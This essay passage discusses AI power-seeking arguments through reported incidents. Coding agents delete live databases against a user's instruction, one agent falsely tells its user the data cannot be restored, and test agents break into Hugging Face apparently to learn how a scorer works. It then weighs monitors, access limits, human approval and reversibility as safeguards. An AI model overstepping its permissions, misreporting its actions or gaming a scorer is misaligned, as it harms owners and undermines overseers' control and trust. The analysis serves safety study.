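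### What AI agents have done

Coding agents, which write and run programs for a user, have done damage without gaining anything from it. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the product and had told it to make no changes. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he found that he could. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-hire firms. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the deletion also removed the backups, though the hosting company later recovered the data.

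Neither agent had more options after the deletion than before, so these are cases of harm without a gain in power. The damage required very little ability, since a simple script with the same permissions could have done it. The agents were not especially weak, however. The one at PocketOS used Claude Opus 4.6, the model that found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Each failure affected only one company and its customers. The cases are publicly known because the owners described them, so they don't show how often agents cause such damage.

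The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, was much more elaborate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of cyber skills worked together to attack Hugging Face's systems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and judged in an August report that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

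If METR is right, the agents broke into Hugging Face because access was useful for something else, not because they wanted control for its own sake or meant to do harm. They still gained access that nobody had given them, which makes the break-in a case of harm from seeking power, in Carlsmith's broad sense, rather than harm with no gain in power. The hide-and-seek players sought power in much the same way when they took the blocks.

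The break-in also bears on Thorstad's test of GPT-4o. OpenAI's agents could presumably have explained why breaking into a company is wrong, but they did it anyway. Their behaviour is much better evidence than the test of how agents act when they have a task to complete. It still falls far short of showing that agents would pursue power until they had disempowered humanity, which is the claim Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to establish.

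The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI took until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, to find that its own agents had probably carried it out. Carlsmith's expectation that people will notice and correct a problem may therefore be too optimistic if the harm takes only days.

No weak optimiser caused a catastrophe in any of these incidents. The deletions required hardly any ability, but they were small in scale. The attack on Hugging Face reached another organisation, but it involved highly capable agents working together and still caused nothing close to civilisation-wide harm.

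### Safeguards that do not depend on detecting power-seeking

Carlsmith calls a system *PS-aligned* if it never seeks power in ways its designers didn't intend. The controller that cuts off a town during storms could pass a perfect test of PS-alignment, and so could a coding agent that uses permissions it already has to delete a database. By Turner and colleagues' definition, destroying something usually counts as seeking less power than leaving it alone, so a monitor that checked only for attempts to gain power could rate the deletion as unusually safe.

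Limits on access work whatever the cause of the harm. An agent that can't write to the live database can't delete it, whether through malice, confusion or bad luck. After its agent deleted Lemkin's data, Replit began separating the databases its agents use for development from the live ones. If an agent needs to make dangerous changes, its owner can require a person to approve them. If that person wrongly approves one harmful request in 100, the check makes an accident 100 times less likely, a difference of 6.6 bits. The check helps much less if the person gets used to approving everything.

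Harmful actions that get through do less damage if they can be reversed. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, it has almost the same power in both, provided it cares about the distant future. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. An owner who can restore a deleted database in one step has therefore lost almost none of their options. This protection depends on keeping the means of recovery out of reach of the agent that might do the damage. At PocketOS, the agent could reach the backups.

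A highly capable agent may get round limits on access, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A check for power-seeking is useful in such cases because it looks for agents acquiring new access. For a weak optimiser, which actions the owner has already made available matters more. The destruction of a city can't be undone, so protection against an accidental missile launch has to come almost entirely from the controls between the alarm and the launch.
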